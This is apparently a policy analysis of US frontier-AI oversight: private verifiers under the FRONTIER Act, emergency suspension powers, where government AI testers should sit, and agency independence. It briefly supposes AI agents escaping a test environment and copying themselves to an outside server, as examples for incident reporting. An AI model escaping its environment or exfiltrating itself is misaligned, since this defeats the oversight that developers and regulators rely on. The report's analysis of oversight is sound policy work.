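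The verifier, a private organisation, would be the first to judge whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk under the bill's test, and that judgement depends partly on values.

After each report, the developer has 14 days to say what it will do about the verifier's recommendations, and the verifier has seven days to say whether that is enough. But the bill does not clearly oblige the developer to adopt any of them. The developer can be fined only for failing to hire a verifier, give it access or respond on time. If a developer rejected every recommendation, the Under Secretary could order another assessment, but would have little power to force a change unless the developer had broken its own plan or the risk became imminent. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes the verifier model, praises the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies close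 such gaps earlier.

The Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if its plan was misleading, if it loses its independence or if technology makes its methods obsolete. A verifier also loses its licence if models it verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless it identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This exception would give verifiers a strong reason to put their warnings in writing.

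The licensing rules could take 180 days to write, and the largest developers must hire a verifier within a year of the first suitable organisation getting a licence. Even if that licence were issued on the same day as the rules, a developer could wait about 18 months after the bill became law before hiring a verifier.

### Emergency orders and penalties

The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if he finds that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. He did not have this direct power in June. He would have to consult the Under Secretary but would not need the Under Secretary's agreement.

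The process has two stages, a provisional order and a final one. The Secretary can issue a provisional order based on a preliminary assessment of the risk, and it lasts up to 45 days. He must first warn the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent. The developer then has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days to hold it and decide. He must show that adequate evidence supports the order. A final order requires written findings and lasts 90 days, and he can renew it only with new findings. Every order must state the conditions for lifting it, and Congress must receive a copy within three days.

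Under this bill, the 18-day restriction on Fable could have begun and ended as a provisional order. Only a federal court in Washington, D.C., could review an emergency order, and it would have to wait until the order was final unless the challenge was constitutional. Anthropic would therefore have had no quick way to ask a judge whether the evidence was good enough. But the government would have had to give Anthropic its preliminary reasons in writing, and Commerce would have had to publish an explanation when it lifted the order. These requirements would mostly have resolved Sexton's complaint about the government's silence.

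It is less clear whether Fable would have met the bill's test. The bill defines catastrophic risk in terms of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage, and Amazon's published findings seem to fall far short of that. But Anthropic's best-known defence, that eight other models could do the same task, might not have helped much, because the bill disregards information only if people can also get it from a source other than an AI model of this general kind.

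The emergency power would also be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to stop an official who tried another way. Officials could not, for example, issue another export-control letter for that reason. An official could still give a different reason, such as access by a foreign military, and a court would have to decide whether to believe it.

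Most violations of the disclosure and verification rules carry a fine of up to $1 million a day each. Failing to register carries a fine of $10,000 a day. Defying an emergency order carries a fine of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who does so wilfully can go to prison for up to ten years. A fine of $1 million a day would badly hurt a company that had only just reached the top tier, because the threshold of $5 billion in revenue over three years works out to about $4.6 million a day. A company with ten times the revenue might treat the same fine as a cost of doing business.

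### Where the bill came from, and where it stands

The bill began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June. Saxena reports that they split up the draft because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees. The draft would have moved CAISI out of NIST. It would also have had CAISI license the verifiers, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The July bill does not mention CAISI and omits the draft's whistleblower protections.

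Much of the dispute has been about state laws. For three years, the draft would have overridden state rules on how companies build AI models. The July bill's override has no time limit but covers only state rules on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the override is aimed at laws like those in California, New York and Illinois. Technology companies want one national standard. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, wants Congress to match the strongest state protections, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

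On 19 November Trahan proposed a compromise called floor preemption, under which state laws stricter than the federal law would remain in force. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide which laws are stricter. If a state demanded faster incident reports but fewer audits than the federal law, it would not be obvious which law was stricter.

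The bill has sponsors from both parties, but by early September the House of Representatives had only referred it to two committees. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. By the end of that month Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without him, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarise. Her version would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Like H.R. 9363 and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the FRONTIER Act will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

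Its prospects in the next Congress are uncertain. Frank Pallone, a New Jersey Democrat, is in line to chair the committee handling it, according to Keith's *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports bipartisan support for mandatory rules on frontier models, but warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law hard to predict.

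### Can private verifiers do the job?

One argument for private verifiers is that skilled testers are scarce, and a private organisation can usually hire them faster and pay them more than a government office can. METR and Redwood Research, the outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face intrusion, are both private.

Supporters also think verifiers would adapt faster than a rulebook. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, likes that the bill sets a goal and lets licensed organisations work out how to measure progress towards it, rather than writing detailed technical standards into law. An organisation that finds a better test for dangerous biological knowledge can start using it without waiting for Congress or a new regulation.

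Several of these advocates have a stake in the outcome. Fathom's mission is to promote the verifier model, so the bill's success would further that mission. OpenAI's blueprint would free the company from state laws on the same risks and give CAISI no power to block its products. The organisations that might apply for licences would gain customers who are legally required to buy. Some of the industry critics who attacked the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime" also have a stake, because they would have to pay for it.

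The main danger is that verifiers will serve the companies that pay them. Sexton warns that they could become "rubber stamps". The bill's rules on conflicts of interest would help, but developers would still choose their own verifiers, and some would choose the one they expected to be most lenient.

The threat of losing a licence is supposed to prevent this, but it may not work well for rare disasters. A lenient verifier could approve weak safeguards for years without a disaster, and it would look as competent as a strict one. The bill also protects verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes unless a victim proves, by clear and convincing evidence, that wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Verifiers would therefore be accountable to the Under Secretary but hardly at all to the people harmed, although Fathom describes them as "accountable for real-world outcomes".

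Aviation shows how delegated safety checks can fail. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let some employees of aircraft manufacturers certify designs on its behalf, because it does not have enough staff to check everything. Boeing used this system for the 737 MAX, whose new MCAS software could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

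In its final report of September 2020, the House Transportation Committee found that Boeing employees acting for the FAA had failed to pass on important safety information. Some knew, for example, that a test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS and had considered the result catastrophic. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, about four in ten respondents who did this work said they had felt undue pressure.

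The FRONTIER Act avoids the worst feature of that system, since a verifier's staff would not work for the developer. Their findings would also go straight to the government. But airlines already could not carry passengers in an aircraft that the FAA had not certified, and the bill would not give the Under Secretary a comparable power. The FAA's power did little good because the agency did not fully understand the software it was certifying. Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development, and key FAA officials did not know how much it had changed.

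An Under Secretary who received only verifiers' reports could end up in a similar position. The bill allows that official to demand a second assessment, but a verifier would carry it out, and the bill gives government testers no right to examine the model themselves. Congress could fix this by giving CAISI a right of access and having it repeat some of each verifier's tests. Developers and verifiers would not know which results CAISI would check, so they would have to be careful with all of them. Government testers could also use classified information, which Sexton notes would be harder for private verifiers to get.

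### Would review before release become a bottleneck?

Opponents of required testing and licensing worry that a small government office would hold up every release. Developers release new frontier models every few months and update them in between, so a six-month review could finish after the company had replaced the model. Sexton cites the Food and Drug Administration as an example of a slow agency, which in June 2026 approved a sunscreen ingredient that people in Europe and Asia had used for years.

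Delay could also help foreign competitors that face no review. CAISI put the Chinese model GLM-5.2 about six months behind comparable American models. If every American release waited a month, the American lead would fall to about five months. But it wouldn't keep falling with each release, because a company could train its next model while waiting for a decision on the last one.

OpenAI proposes that the law set a time limit for CAISI's evaluation. If CAISI missed the deadline because it lacked people or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty. The law would also specify how much a model has to change before it needs another evaluation. De Mooy's proposal for the voluntary 30-day process would work similarly.

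A deadline protects companies from a slow agency, but if Congress underfunds the agency, models would pass because nobody had finished testing them. The models that take longest to test may well be the most capable. A company could also use up the time by giving testers poor access, so the review period should start only when the testers have everything they need.

Sexton's tiered release would make the wait less harmful, because hospitals, banks and power companies could use a new model to find their own weaknesses during the review. He also points out that the present system is unpredictable. A fixed 30-day review would be longer than the interruption to either Fable or GPT-5.6, but a company could plan for it.

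Congress would still have to decide what happens if the testing deadline passes while testers still have unanswered questions. Letting the release go ahead is reasonable for a model that stays on its developer's computers, if the Secretary has an emergency power to restrict it later. It is much riskier for a model whose weights anyone can download, because no order can recall the copies. The FRONTIER Act partly reflects this difference by listing the release of a model's weights as an example of a change significant enough to require a new assessment of catastrophic risk, but it does not make the developer wait for approval. A stricter rule for downloadable models alone would address the most irreversible cases without delaying most commercial releases.

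### Why the statute has to be explicit

Companies would probably challenge any of the stronger powers in court, and the courts now give agencies less room to apply an old law to a new problem. For forty years judges generally accepted an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable, a practice called Chevron deference after a 1984 case. The Supreme Court ended it in June 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means.

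In that case, federal officials had required some herring boat operators to pay for the observers who monitored their fishing, although the statute did not expressly allow this. The Supreme Court set aside lower-court rulings that had deferred to the agency, but did not decide whether the charge was lawful. A Commerce Secretary who used general powers over technical standards to make AI companies hire and pay private verifiers could expect a similar lawsuit.

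The Court has also said, in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) and other cases, that an agency needs clear authorization from Congress before it claims a power of vast economic or political significance. The power to require licences for frontier models would probably qualify. The effect of these rulings on export controls is less clear, because *Loper Bright* interprets the Administrative Procedure Act, most of which does not apply to export-control decisions.

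Congress can still leave details to an agency if it does so explicitly. Under *Loper Bright*, a statute may give an agency the job of defining a term, and judges then check whether the agency stayed within its limits and reasoned properly. The FRONTIER Act does this for updated models by requiring the Under Secretary to write criteria for what counts as a "substantial modification". Officials could then revise the criteria, within the statutory definition, as developers change how they work.

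The bill is less precise about "loss of control", which it neither defines nor expressly directs the Under Secretary to define. Suppose an agent left its test environment for an hour, did no damage and then stopped. Its developer might decide there was nothing to report, and the Under Secretary might disagree. A judge would have to settle the question without deferring to the Under Secretary, probably long after the 72 hours had passed. Adding a sentence that gives the Under Secretary the power to define the term would let officials settle the question in advance.

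## Where in government should the technical experts sit?

An official with the power to suspend a model still needs someone to work out what the model can do. The government's main testing team, CAISI, is part of NIST. Legislators, officials and think tanks have suggested four other places for this work: a different part of the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, a security agency such as the NSA, or a new federally funded research and development center (FFRDC). The choice affects which secrets testers can use, whom the government can hire and how much companies are willing to share.

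The ratings in the table are judgements.

| Home | Trust of industry | Classified facilities and computing | Weapons expertise | Hiring freedom | Who proposes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | High | Limited | Borrows it from other agencies | Limited by federal rules | H.R. 9363; the Senate's Future of AI Innovation Act |
| Elsewhere in Commerce | Fairly high, unless the office gains power over companies | Limited | Borrows it | Limited, unless Congress loosens the rules | June draft of the Great American AI Act |
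| Energy Department | Moderate | Extensive | Strongest on nuclear weapons | Considerable at laboratories that contractors run | Hawley–Blumenthal bill |
| NSA | Mixed | Extensive | Strongest on cyber | Own hiring system, but slow security checks | Executive Order 14409, for cyber tests only |
| New FFRDC | Unproven | Would have to build or borrow them | Would have to hire it | Greatest | National AI Laboratory proposal |

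### The case for NIST

NIST began in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards, and most of its work is still measurement. Its staff produce reference materials, calibrate instruments and help industries agree on technical standards. NIST regulates hardly anyone, so a company can show it a weakness in a product without alerting an agency that could fine the company.

Encryption is probably the best example of what this neutrality can achieve. In 1997 NIST invited cryptographers from any country to propose a new standard. It published the designs and gave rivals time to attack them. In 2000 it chose a design by two Belgians that banks and phone makers around the world still use. The Federation of American Scientists cites NIST's encryption standards as a model for AI safety benchmarks.

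That record supports the view of Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, that CAISI should focus on standards. MeriTalk reports that he argued standards would help AI spread through many industries. A hospital, for instance, is more likely to buy a diagnostic model if it trusts the test behind the model's advertised accuracy. If CAISI kept strictly to standards, another agency would have to do much of the search for dangerous capabilities, although by July Kratsios was praising that work too.

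Most of the bills would keep CAISI in NIST. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would do so and would allow, but not require, the Commerce Secretary to study moving the centre elsewhere in the department. Another House bill, H.R. 8516, would have NIST's director set up the centre, according to the legislation website Bill Sponsor. The Senate's bill would also put it in NIST and add an AI testing programme shared by several agencies, according to congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026).

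### Does security testing fit a standards agency?

Standards work is usually slow and public, but security testing often has to be fast and secret. Suppose a tester finds that an unreleased model can break into hospital networks. A standards scientist would want other laboratories to repeat the experiment and would then publish the method. A security specialist would tell as few people as possible until the hospitals had fixed their systems. H.R. 9363 is closer to the scientist's approach, since CAISI's publications would go through NIST's internal review where practicable.

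Companies may also struggle to see CAISI as a neutral partner when its staff are trying to break their products. After the order against Fable, they have reason to fear that a bad test result will reach officials who can take a product off the market. Some of that suspicion could spread to the rest of NIST, which needs the same companies' help with ordinary technical standards.

NIST's buildings are another weakness. The Federation of American Scientists cites reports that NIST's offices are "crumbling", which would make them a poor place to keep model weights that foreign spies want.

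But NIST already does some work that is urgent and unwelcome. Under a law Congress passed in 2002, after the World Trade Center collapsed, NIST investigates major building failures. Its teams can enter the site and demand evidence. They recommend changes to building codes, and other bodies decide whether to adopt them. H.R. 9363 would let CAISI run classified tests under voluntary agreements, so it could do classified work while staying in NIST. A lack of money and secure rooms looks like a bigger obstacle than NIST's culture.

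### Out of NIST but still in Commerce

The June discussion draft from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan would apparently move CAISI out of NIST, though it does not explicitly order the move. Section 102 of the draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), gives the Commerce Secretary 60 days to establish the centre and another three months to appoint its director. It does not place the centre in NIST, and it lists NIST's laboratories among the organisations the director must collaborate with. *Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) describes CAISI as "housed within the Department of Commerce" and also treats NIST as an outside partner.

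Cybersecurity Dive described the draft as writing NIST's CAISI into law, while Transformer took it to mean moving the centre out of NIST. Transformer's reading fits the text better, but a secretary could probably comply by leaving the centre where it is. The draft also has no clause that transfers staff, equipment or agreements with companies, so a secretary who opened a new office might have to negotiate new testing agreements while the old CAISI carried on in NIST.

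The best reason for moving CAISI out of NIST is that the draft would give it a regulator's work. CAISI would license and discipline private verifiers, collect fees from the largest developers and refer possible violations to the Attorney General. Moving this work elsewhere would help NIST stay neutral. It would also bring CAISI closer to the secretary, who controls export restrictions.

That closeness has a drawback, because the secretary, who would choose the director without going through NIST, is also responsible for promoting American companies' sales abroad. The centre would also not be guaranteed to last, because the draft's section on CAISI would expire after three years. H.R. 9363 has a similar clause with a five-year limit.

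CAISI could advise the White House directly while remaining part of NIST. Both the draft and H.R. 9363 would include its director in White House interagency meetings on AI policy. Both would also let the director send assessments straight to the National Security Council (NSC), which coordinates security policy for the President.

Transformer wrote in the summer that after the midterm elections Congress might again consider moving CAISI out of NIST, but that the move was unlikely to happen soon.

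### An enlarged centre with its own secure laboratory

The Federation of American Scientists has published a proposal to keep the centre in Commerce but make it much larger. It calls the result CAISI+. The centre would have three directorates, each with a different job:

- Evaluations would test models for dangerous capabilities, and for behaviour such as deceiving their users or seeking power.
- Emergency response would assess sudden threats and warn the President.
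- Research would work on making AI systems reliable and keeping them under human control.

By law, CAISI+'s director would become the President's principal adviser on AI risks. The director could put warnings in the President's daily intelligence briefing and call emergency meetings of the NSC's senior committees. The power to call these meetings is unusual for the head of a technical centre, since one of the committees consists mainly of cabinet members. But it would have been useful in June 2026, when CAISI's director held technical meetings with Anthropic and officials only after the government had acted against Fable.

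CAISI+ could also hold a model's weights on its own computers, so a developer could not cut off access during a test. Testers could examine how the model works inside and try removing the refusals it learned in training. The memo estimates that a few hundred advanced chips would be enough, because testing needs far less computing than training.

Protecting those chips would be harder. The proposal calls for a facility with no connection to outside networks, built to withstand attacks by foreign governments. Less sensitive tests would run at the Energy Department's laboratories. Under the proposal, CAISI+ would not hold model weights until the facility was ready, because the risk of theft would be too great.

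Under the proposal, CAISI+ would be fully working by early 2027, which now looks out of reach. The proposal is more cautious about legal powers, as White House offices would first study whether the centre needed the power to compel access to models or demand evidence after an incident. Congress would authorize the centre for five years, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would review it after three.

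The plan addresses much of the objection that NIST is unsuited to security work, because the emergency team would not have to work the way the researchers do. It would help less with hiring, because even with the exemptions the memo proposes from normal federal recruitment rules, CAISI+ would have to compete for staff with companies that pay far more.

### The Energy Department

The Energy Department already has much of what CAISI+ would have to build. Its laboratories have supercomputers and secure buildings, and they have already run classified tests for nuclear risks on Anthropic's models. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would put its mandatory testing programme in this department. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have discussed moving CAISI to the Energy, War or State department. They worry that Commerce's mission of promoting economic growth could sometimes conflict with safety.

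The Energy Department has its own conflict of interest, however, because its supercomputing agreement with AI companies gives it reasons to stay on good terms with them. Testing commercial software would also compete for attention with maintaining nuclear weapons and running large scientific facilities. The department's greatest advantage is in nuclear weapons, but the cases that prompted the government to act in 2026 were about hacking.

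CAISI could use the laboratories without moving out of Commerce. The June draft would have the Energy Secretary and NIST's director jointly run testbeds, which are shared facilities for trying out AI systems. Commerce would have to ensure that these did not duplicate the Energy Department's existing work. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the programme would normally reimburse the laboratories for what it used. Sharing facilities is cheaper than building a second set of classified ones. But CAISI would need an agreement in advance that its tests would take priority over the laboratories' other work in an emergency.

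### The NSA

The NSA knows more than any civilian agency about how foreign governments break into computers, so its testers can compare a model's attacks with methods the public has never seen. According to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times, Executive Order 14409 was a win for Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, who wanted security to count for more in model evaluation. The section on AI threats in a national security memo from the same month mentions security officials but not CAISI.

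The main drawback of putting the experts in security agencies is secrecy. Analysts told the Journal that CAISI, as a civilian agency, had been able to share findings with other researchers, and that this sharing would probably stop if security agencies took more control. Companies may also worry that such agencies will be quick to call a model dangerous. SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* (2026) quotes Rajeev Gupta, a co-founder of Cowbell, who doubted that any agency had enough experts to keep up with new models.

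Another problem is that the NSA is a spy agency, so it may want to keep a software flaw that a model discovers secret, while everyone who uses the software needs it fixed. Its involvement has damaged trust in a technical standard before. In 2006 NIST approved a random-number generator that the NSA had promoted. In 2013 newspapers used documents leaked by Edward Snowden to report that the NSA had built a weakness into the generator. NIST told people to stop using it and later withdrew it.

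That history is a good reason not to give the NSA all of the testing, but it doesn't justify excluding the agency, because no civilian team can reproduce what the NSA knows about foreign attackers. Another agency would have to lead on biological risk in any case, since the NSA has no special expertise in biology.

Three senior CAISI officials may move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to a report in The Information, a technology news site, cited in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited the two men to help manage the centre about six months earlier. Kratsios has emphasised standards and Cairncross security, so sharing the management would not settle what CAISI is for. ABC News reports that some people think closer ties to the President could bring CAISI more prominence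 and perhaps more money.

### A national AI laboratory run as an FFRDC

Another Federation of American Scientists proposal would create a National AI Laboratory, sponsored by the Commerce Department but run by a university or nonprofit organisation. Its staff would not be civil servants, so the laboratory could recruit faster than a government office and pay closer to what companies offer. It is also meant to attract researchers who want to publish, since some have left industry for lower-paid university jobs to do so. Jobs that required them to keep their findings secret would appeal less to these researchers.

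The proposed laboratory would develop ways to measure AI systems, test them for security risks and advise Commerce on export controls. It would not need to train large models, because researchers can study existing ones. A prototype with dozens of researchers and support staff could show fairly soon whether the idea worked. A full version might resemble the Software Engineering Institute, a defence-funded FFRDC at Carnegie Mellon University with about 700 staff.

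The sponsoring agency should choose the question without dictating the laboratory's method. NASA, for example, decided to send a new rover to Mars and gave the job of building and operating it to the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which the California Institute of Technology manages. Similarly, Commerce might ask whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and the AI laboratory would design the experiment.

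Federal rules set four main conditions for a new FFRDC:

1. Existing organisations cannot meet the need.
2. The government has enough expertise to judge the laboratory's work.
3. The sponsor can provide reasonably steady support.
4. The operator works in the public interest and has no organisational conflicts of interest.

The requirement for government expertise means the laboratory could not replace CAISI, which the proposal relies on to oversee the laboratory's work. If Commerce moved all of CAISI's best people into the laboratory, nobody in the department could tell whether the laboratory's results were sound.

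Conflicts of interest may be harder to avoid. Many organisations that know how to test frontier models have worked with the companies that make them, or depend on those companies for access. Commerce would need to find out about these links before choosing an operator.

Setting up the laboratory would also take time. Commerce would have to publish at least three notices over 90 days, invite comments and get its plan through a White House procurement office. It would then sign a renewable agreement for up to five years. Commerce's only existing FFRDC, for cybersecurity, took about 17 months from the first notice in April 2013 to the final contract. At that pace, a laboratory announced in January 2027 would have an operator by about June 2028.

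The proposal acknowledges that other FFRDCs have had problems. The Energy Department tightened oversight of its laboratories after concerns about how it managed them, and critics then complained of micromanagement. Other laboratories drifted into work outside their original purpose, and some sponsors renewed contracts without properly explaining why they had rejected the alternatives.

An FFRDC is a legal form that could exist under several of the other hosts. Most of the Energy Department's national laboratories are already FFRDCs, and one of them could open a testing centre sooner than Commerce could found a new institution. The proposal argues that existing FFRDCs serve other missions, which is true of their present work but doesn't rule out giving one of them a new task.

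### Promoting an industry while policing it

The Federation of American Scientists' laboratory would help American companies sell AI abroad and also look for dangers in their models. CAISI already has a similar mix of duties, since NIST also expects it to oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. A finding that a leading American model is unsafe could help foreign governments argue for such regulation.

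The best-known American example of this conflict is the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). Congress created it in 1946 to take over the wartime nuclear programme from the army. In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to own reactors, and told the AEC both to encourage the new industry and to license its plants. The AEC also made nuclear weapons and ran the national laboratories.

By the early 1970s, a dispute over emergency reactor cooling had exposed the weakness of this arrangement. If a pipe breaks and a reactor loses its cooling water, a backup system has to get more water to the fuel before the fuel melts. In small-scale tests in Idaho, most of the backup water escaped through the break without reaching the simulated fuel. The tests were too crude to show that a full-size system would fail, but they raised serious doubts about whether it would work.

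The AEC held long public hearings on the problem in 1972 and 1973. Engineers from its own laboratories testified that they were less confident than the agency, and some said managers had discouraged them from raising concerns. The division that developed new reactors also controlled the money for safety research until 1973, when the AEC's chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, moved that research into a separate division.

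Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and safety rules. Another new agency took over weapons work, the laboratories and reactor development, and became part of the Energy Department in 1977. Congress was concerned about conflicts of interest, but after the 1973 oil embargo it also wanted a single agency for energy research.

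The split gave the NRC a clear duty to protect the public, along with its own research office. Attitudes did not change immediately, partly because many of the same people kept the same jobs. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission found that the old habit of promoting nuclear power still influenced the regulator. The government's own weapons plants remained outside the NRC's control, and Congress did not create an outside board to check their safety until 1988.

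The comparison with AI is useful but limited. The AEC had developed much of the technology it regulated, and its laboratories depended on the programme's success, whereas CAISI doesn't build frontier models. CAISI also doesn't grant licences, so a promotional bias could distort its reports but could not by itself put an unsafe model on the market. The conflict would be more serious if Congress gave CAISI the powers in the June draft.

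Splitting the AEC was also easier because it had a large regulatory staff to transfer. CAISI is so small that dividing it could leave two teams, each too weak to do its job. Moving export promotion and foreign lobbying from CAISI to another part of Commerce would be simpler and would keep the testers together.

A regulator that thinks only about safety can be too cautious, because people blame it for accidents but rarely for useful products that never appear. In 2024 Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to revise its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear technology.

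Gupta prefers another nuclear example, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the industry founded after Three Mile Island. He told SecureWorld that in an AI version, developers would supply money, experts and technical resources, and the government would supply legal authority. This could ease the shortage of testers, but the experts would be judging models made by the companies that pay them, so government testers would still have to check the experts' work.

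### Who tests, and who decides?

Different people can test a model and decide what happens to it. MeriTalk reports that Obernolte sees CAISI's evaluations as part of a "regulatory toolbox" for agencies that oversee particular industries. CAISI would supply the measurements, and a medical or banking regulator would use them.

The drawback of this division is that officials can ignore the testers' findings. Britain's AI Security Institute also lacks direct regulatory powers, but according to Transformer it has more influence than CAISI. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. Regular contact with decision-makers may matter more than which department employs the testers.

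H.R. 9363 and the June draft may separate testing from decisions too strictly. Under either text, no government could use information a company gave CAISI as a basis for regulating the company's related activities. The rule would encourage companies to admit problems. But if a developer gave CAISI a log showing that an AI agent had copied itself to an outside server, the rule, read literally, could stop the Commerce Secretary from using that log to restrict the agent. It is also unclear whether CAISI's own test results would count as information from the company.

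In the June draft, the rule also covers information from organisations that evaluate AI systems. A private verifier's report might so be unusable against a developer, even though the draft requires CAISI to refer problems in such reports to the Attorney General.

Congress could keep the protection for routine disclosures and make an exception for imminent catastrophic risks. It could also require any official who restricts a model to get a written opinion from government testers, beforehand or, in an emergency, within a few days. The official could disagree but would have to explain why. The testers could then work in more than one agency, with the Energy Department examining nuclear risks, the NSA examining hacking, and a civilian team in Commerce dealing with the companies and publishing what it safely could.

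## How independent should they be of the President and of the companies?

On 8 November 2026 the Associated Press reported that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials, who stayed anonymous to protect people still working at CAISI. According to ABC News, critics worry that the arrangement could politicise decisions about cybersecurity and biological weapons, and that somebody could alter or mute CAISI's findings to suit the technology industry.

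Others think that being closer to the President could make CAISI more prominent and perhaps better funded. In October a White House official said that the White House's trouble coordinating with the Commerce Department was a reason for moving CAISI's leaders closer to AI decisions, according to a Reuters report citing The Information. The Fable case gives this view some support, since CAISI had little part in that decision.

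There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a CAISI finding. Officials had already told CAISI in June to stop publishing, so the White House didn't need a new reporting line to silence it. The informal line mainly makes it harder to find out who gave an instruction. If the Commerce Secretary orders a change to a report, he will probably leave documents that a congressional committee can ask for. A phone call from the White House leaves fewer records, and presidents often refuse to let Congress question their personal staff.

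Informal arrangements also depend on who holds which job. Under the October plan, CAISI's leaders would have reported partly to National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. Less than six weeks later, the White House replaced him, and doing so was one of Stephen Miller's first tasks as the new chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. Jay Clayton, who chairs the Super Intelligence Force, became acting director, according to MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation*.

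### The end of removal protection

For about ninety years, Congress made agencies independent mainly through removal protection, a statutory rule that the President may dismiss an official only for stated causes. The usual causes are "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", so a disagreement about policy is not enough. The Supreme Court upheld such a rule in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), after President Roosevelt dismissed William Humphrey from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without giving one of the stated causes. The Court reasoned that the President did not need full control over the FTC because its work resembled that of a legislature or a court.

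The Supreme Court overruled that decision by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*, on 29 June 2026. In March 2025 President Trump had fired the FTC's two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives executive power to the President alone, so the President must be able to dismiss anyone who exercises it for him. The FTC exercised it by writing binding rules, deciding cases against companies and suing them in court.

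Any regulator of frontier AI would need at least one of these powers. The FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary, for example, would write binding requirements for developers. If Congress gave that work to a commission with removal protection, a court would almost certainly strike down the protection. The commission itself would probably survive, because the Supreme Court has usually struck down only the removal clause in such cases.

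The ruling does not end removal protection for every official. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld it for the governors of the Federal Reserve, because central banking has a "distinct historical tradition" of independence. An AI agency could not claim a similar tradition. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the Court also did not decide whether Congress can still protect "inferior officers", who have limited authority and work under a more senior official. The FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary would probably be one, since the Commerce Secretary would appoint them. The Court has let Congress protect some inferior officers in the past, but even a protected Under Secretary would work for a secretary whom the President can fire.

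The ruling may affect ordinary civil servants too. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that it could give Trump direct control over virtually all federal employees. She noted that the Court mentioned no exception for the laws that protect many of them from arbitrary dismissal. Lower courts will have to decide whether one exists, and until they do, CAISI scientists cannot be sure how secure their jobs are.

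### Fixed terms, party balance and White House review

Fixed terms are still lawful, but without removal protection they only limit how long an official may stay. They have some value because a new President who wants an official gone has to dismiss them openly. If the post needs Senate confirmation, the Senate then votes on the replacement.

Many commissions also limit how many members can come from one party. The limit stops a President from filling every seat with his own supporters, but it doesn't require him to fill the other party's seats. After Trump fired Slaughter and Bedoya, the FTC had only Republican members. Congress could require a supermajority vote, so that a commission could not act without support from at least one member of the minority party. The Congressional Research Service warns that such rules might make an agency much slower or stop it from acting.

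The White House has also tightened its control over what commissions do. In February 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14215, which requires independent regulatory agencies to send significant rules to the White House budget office for review before publishing them. Their chairs must consult the White House about priorities, and their staff must follow the President's and the Attorney General's interpretations of the law. The order exempts the Federal Reserve's monetary policy. A later President could revoke the order, but *Slaughter* makes it easier to enforce because the President can fire a chair who ignores it.

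The order would matter a great deal to a commission that wrote rules for AI developers, but less to a body that only tested models and reported the results, because a test report is not a regulation.

### A board that investigates but does not regulate

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is the best-known American body with influence but little power over companies. It investigates every civil aviation accident in the country and the most significant accidents in other kinds of transport. It determines the probable cause and recommends changes, but it has no regulatory authority, according to CBS News' *NTSB member who responded to D.C. midair crash fired by White House*. Congress separated it from the Transportation Department in 1974 so that it could criticise the department's regulators.

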